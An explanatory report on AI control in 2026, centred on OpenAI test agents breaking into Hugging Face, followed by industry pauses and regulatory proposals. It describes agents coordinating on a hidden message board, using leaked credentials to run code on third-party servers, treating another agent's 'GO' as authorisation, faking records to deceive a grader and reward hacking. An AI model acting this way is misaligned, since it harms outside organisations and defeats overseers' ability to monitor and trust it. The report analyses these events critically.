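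A harder case followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis states where a certain function equals zero, and a proof would tell mathematicians a great deal about how prime numbers are spread out. Nobody had verified the proof when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported on it in late November. Specialists may need months to check a long proof. If AI systems produced such proofs every week, people would have to let software check them and might no longer understand why the results were true. They could still use the results, but their control would depend on the software and on whether someone had stated each problem correctly.

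In biology, laboratories slow the process down. Clark mentions viruses that researchers designed with AI. In 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. People had to make and test about 300 designs, of which 16 worked. The results could eventually help doctors treat infections that resist antibiotics. Such work extends control over nature, but Clark warns that AI could also help someone design a biological weapon, which would give its owner power over other people.

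### What the speakers gain

All of these speakers benefit if investors believe them. When Clark gave his lecture, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, according to press reports. Trading began on 19 November, and the shares rose 17 percent above the offer price. Alpöge announced his proof the next day. Clark's warnings could also benefit Anthropic. The Trump administration and others have accused the company of spreading fear to win regulation that would hurt its competitors.

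Critics of corporate authority complain about this pattern, but it doesn't make the claims false. Some sceptics have interests too. LeCun, for example, founded a company that is betting on a different approach to AI. The validity of Alpöge's proof doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price, and any competent mathematician can check it for mistakes.

Outsiders can't check the evidence for faster AI research in the same way. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The risk of speeding up competitors is a serious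 concern for anyone who wants AI to slow down. But withholding the details also lets a company decide how much the public may know about whether machines are taking over their own development. thezvi supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let elected officials see the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

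## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the pauses that followed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a running copy of an AI model that works on a task by itself and logs its reasoning as it goes. OpenAI had lost track of its agents. Outsiders know far more about this incident than about machines improving machines, where they can check little of what AI companies report.

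### Two months of warnings

OpenAI ran its agents in isolated virtual computers and intended most of them to have no contact with the internet or each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a service that supplied software to all of them. By the end of the month, agents had also used that service to reach the internet.

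An OpenAI team noticed both problems in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. A week later, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally wiped the agents' messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The people who handled the crash did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

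The agents had a new message board within about a day. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. Over the next few days, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. It reported the intrusion to the police and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. An alert there on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, a week after the attack had ended and about eight weeks after OpenAI staff had seen the first signs.

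### Seven hundred agents and a grader that wasn't there

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined the board. Around 95 percent of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

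The agents divided the work. One handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of their assignments. Some acted as recruiters, looking for agents that had nearly used up their computing budget and pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but help the group. The group was also fairly disorderly. Agents interfered in each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

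All of them had started with a test of whether they could exploit particular flaws in software. Each had to obtain a hidden answer as proof, and many of the tasks were impossible. Before the break-in, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

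(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

The agents had learned how to calculate the answers within hours of setting up the board, although early reports said that they were trying to steal them. Their logs show that they expected a grader to check how they had got each answer, and they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the grader. But OpenAI's grader made no such check. The agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had, so the attack could not have improved their results.

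The agents also worked on falsifying their own records. Wijk and colleagues found faked results in about 7 percent of the transcripts, and all of them appeared to be small trials. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated grader rather than people. This is only mildly reassuring, because people would be reading the same records.

OpenAI found that its training may have encouraged this behavior. During one training run, agents increasingly probed systems they were supposed to leave alone, and some got rewards for it. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software, broke into the test, copied the original and received a high reward.

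OpenAI had also left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It says that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software can make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer in the same test. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its monitors, so the estimate may be too optimistic.

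### Did people lose control?

Barrat took the break-in as proof of lost control, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence called it reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not want. Shivam reports Ó hÉigeartaigh's reason: the model never deviated from the objective it was given, to maximise its score.

The two readings are compatible, because Ó hÉigeartaigh was talking about where the goal came from. People can lose control of something that has no aims of its own, such as a lorry with failed brakes.

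His explanation also looks less complete than it did in July. The August reports describe agents that dropped their own tasks to collect access and login details for the group. One agent noted that the attack was outside its instructions and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Chasing a score explains how the attack began, but by the third day some agents were taking their goals from other agents. A few others called the attack unethical in their logs and left the board.

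Barrat's reading, by contrast, overstates the loss of control. Hugging Face removed the intruders by cancelling their access, and OpenAI shut down the tests once it knew what was happening. Neither step would have worked if people had really lost control.

Still, people were lucky. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process killed them unexpectedly. This and the wiping of the first message board were two of the agents' biggest setbacks, and apparently nobody intended either to hinder them. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point, but for most of that time it did not know they were doing anything that called for it.

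The agents' misbehaviour and the success in stopping them are only weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave and whether people could stop it. The agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist, which a far more intelligent system might not do. Nobody deliberately tried to shut them down during the attack, so there is no evidence of how hard they would have resisted.

A single incident can't show how often such tests go wrong. This one came to light because it went badly, and OpenAI has not said how many similar tests went well. But it was not unique, since by October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

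OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any important removals. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should answer that question and also trace the behaviour to particular training runs, which could take months.

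The investigators also had too much material to read, so they gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. People may increasingly have to check machines this way.

### OpenAI stops and starts again

AI companies, their staff and the White House made the main responses to the incident and to the wider worry about the companies' control of their systems.

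| Response in 2026 | Who decided | Who could have overruled them | Could anyone outside enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | More than 1,100 researchers | Nobody, but companies and governments could ignore it | No |
| OpenAI's two-week pause, August | OpenAI | Its board | No |
| Amodei's essay and pledge, September | Anthropic's chief executive | Its board, on the pledge | No |
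| OpenAI's 11-day pause, September | OpenAI | Its board | No |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Its board | No |
| White House accord, September | President Trump and six companies | Congress, by passing a law | No |
| Anthropic's training delay, November | Anthropic | Its board | No |

"Pacing the Frontier", signed by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case automated research began to move faster than institutions could follow. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, explained that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

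Within a few weeks, his own employer, OpenAI, did stop unilaterally, though only in part. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused AI development for safety reasons. It paused this time because of the break-in and because it thought a forthcoming model, Astra, might be at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. The framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level.

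OpenAI followed its rule, but it had written the rule itself and decided when it applied. It was also already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted the run two days later, according to its September post "Path to Astra", and AFP reported that it began releasing Astra on 3 September.

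Among the more lasting changes, OpenAI now aims to alert its staff within half an hour of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another half hour that the alarm is false. On 11 July the agents took about 11 hours to get from their first successful theft of data to running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, so a pause within an hour would have been soon enough. The new targets would not have helped in June, when the alarm went off but the staff on duty misjudged it.

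The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had found. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, but did not announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's assurance that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. METR and Redwood had just reported other flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, and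 they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision is probably the best evidence that a company can restrain itself, because OpenAI acted on its own tests while the model was still unreleased.

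The pauses are good evidence for the view that people are still in charge. OpenAI interrupted work on its most valuable products twice in two months, and it says it lost ground to competitors because of the second pause. The systems stayed off until people restarted them. Two short pauses are also evidence, though weak, against the strongest version of Vinge's claim that competition makes progress unstoppable.

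But very few people had the power to stop the systems. Hugging Face had no say in whether the tests resumed, and neither did the other organisations whose systems OpenAI's agents had entered. OpenAI's board could have overruled its executives, but most members of the board that tried this in 2023 were gone within days. The executives could stop the systems and restart them without asking anyone outside the company. This is a small example of the concentrated power that worries writers on AI-enabled coups.

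### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to take the first step alone, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

The second step is legally risky because competitors who agree to slow down could be breaking antitrust law. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be illegal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The government could remove that risk by ordering the slowdown itself, but President Trump was sceptical of slowing down at all.

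His administration offered the companies a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, partly to make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks the team, and an independent committee of the board reads the reports and ensures that problems get fixed.

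These controls would have been useful in June, when one part of OpenAI had information that another part needed. But all four layers end at the company's own board. If a board ignored its auditor, nobody outside the company could use the accord to stop a training run. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he can choose the board. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding".

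The companies later made their commitments more specific. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with officials on 3 December, they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check these promises, although the companies will only "aim to" have the board committees meet by the January date.

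Existing law gives officials more power, but mostly after something has gone wrong. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the break-in, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A federal task force is also considering how liability law applies to AI. The task force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced it on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

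### Anthropic's delay and the proposals of 30 November

No incident prompted Anthropic's pause. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wanted time to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

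METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before supports him. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay used to. Anthropic also has to stop more often to give its safety researchers the same time between capability levels, unless AI speeds up their work just as much. The company has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue, so it will recover some of the lost time. In early December the delay was still in force, and Amodei said he would extend it if the safeguards were not good enough by January.

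He also argued that voluntary steps like this one were not enough and that Congress should write the rules into law. Under his proposals, a regulator could ban the release of a model it found too dangerous, and companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run.

His most unusual proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the next one. A fixed wait would keep the length of each round of improvement from shrinking towards zero, as it does in Vinge's runaway progress. With a 60-day wait, there could be at most six rounds a year, however fast the machines became. Each round could still bring a large improvement, so the wait would limit the speed of an intelligence explosion without ruling it out.

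Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day, calling for a cap on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The cap would rise as safety methods improve. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it and have humans lose control over the future.

A cap on intelligence requires a way to measure it, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. If a model splits a text into *n* pieces and gives the whole text a probability *P*, its perplexity is (1/*P*)^(1/*n*), and lower is better. If two models both give a text a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰⁰, but one splits it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 2,000, their perplexities are 16 and 4, although they predicted the text equally well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged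 that different companies' figures are hard to compare. A regulator could require every company to use the same text and split it the same way, but perplexity would still measure a model's abilities only indirectly, and would be a poor guide to whether the model will break into another company's systems.

UA.News points out that OpenAI did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that exceeded the cap. Amodei explained both, but critics still suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would hurt its competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees. He argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, while the debate over AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown, but his company earns more when others train more models.

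The suspicion about Anthropic is harder to judge because Amodei doesn't say exactly which companies the law should cover. He wants it to apply only to those at or near the frontier, and would leave the threshold for computing power or capability to a regulator that Congress would first have to create.
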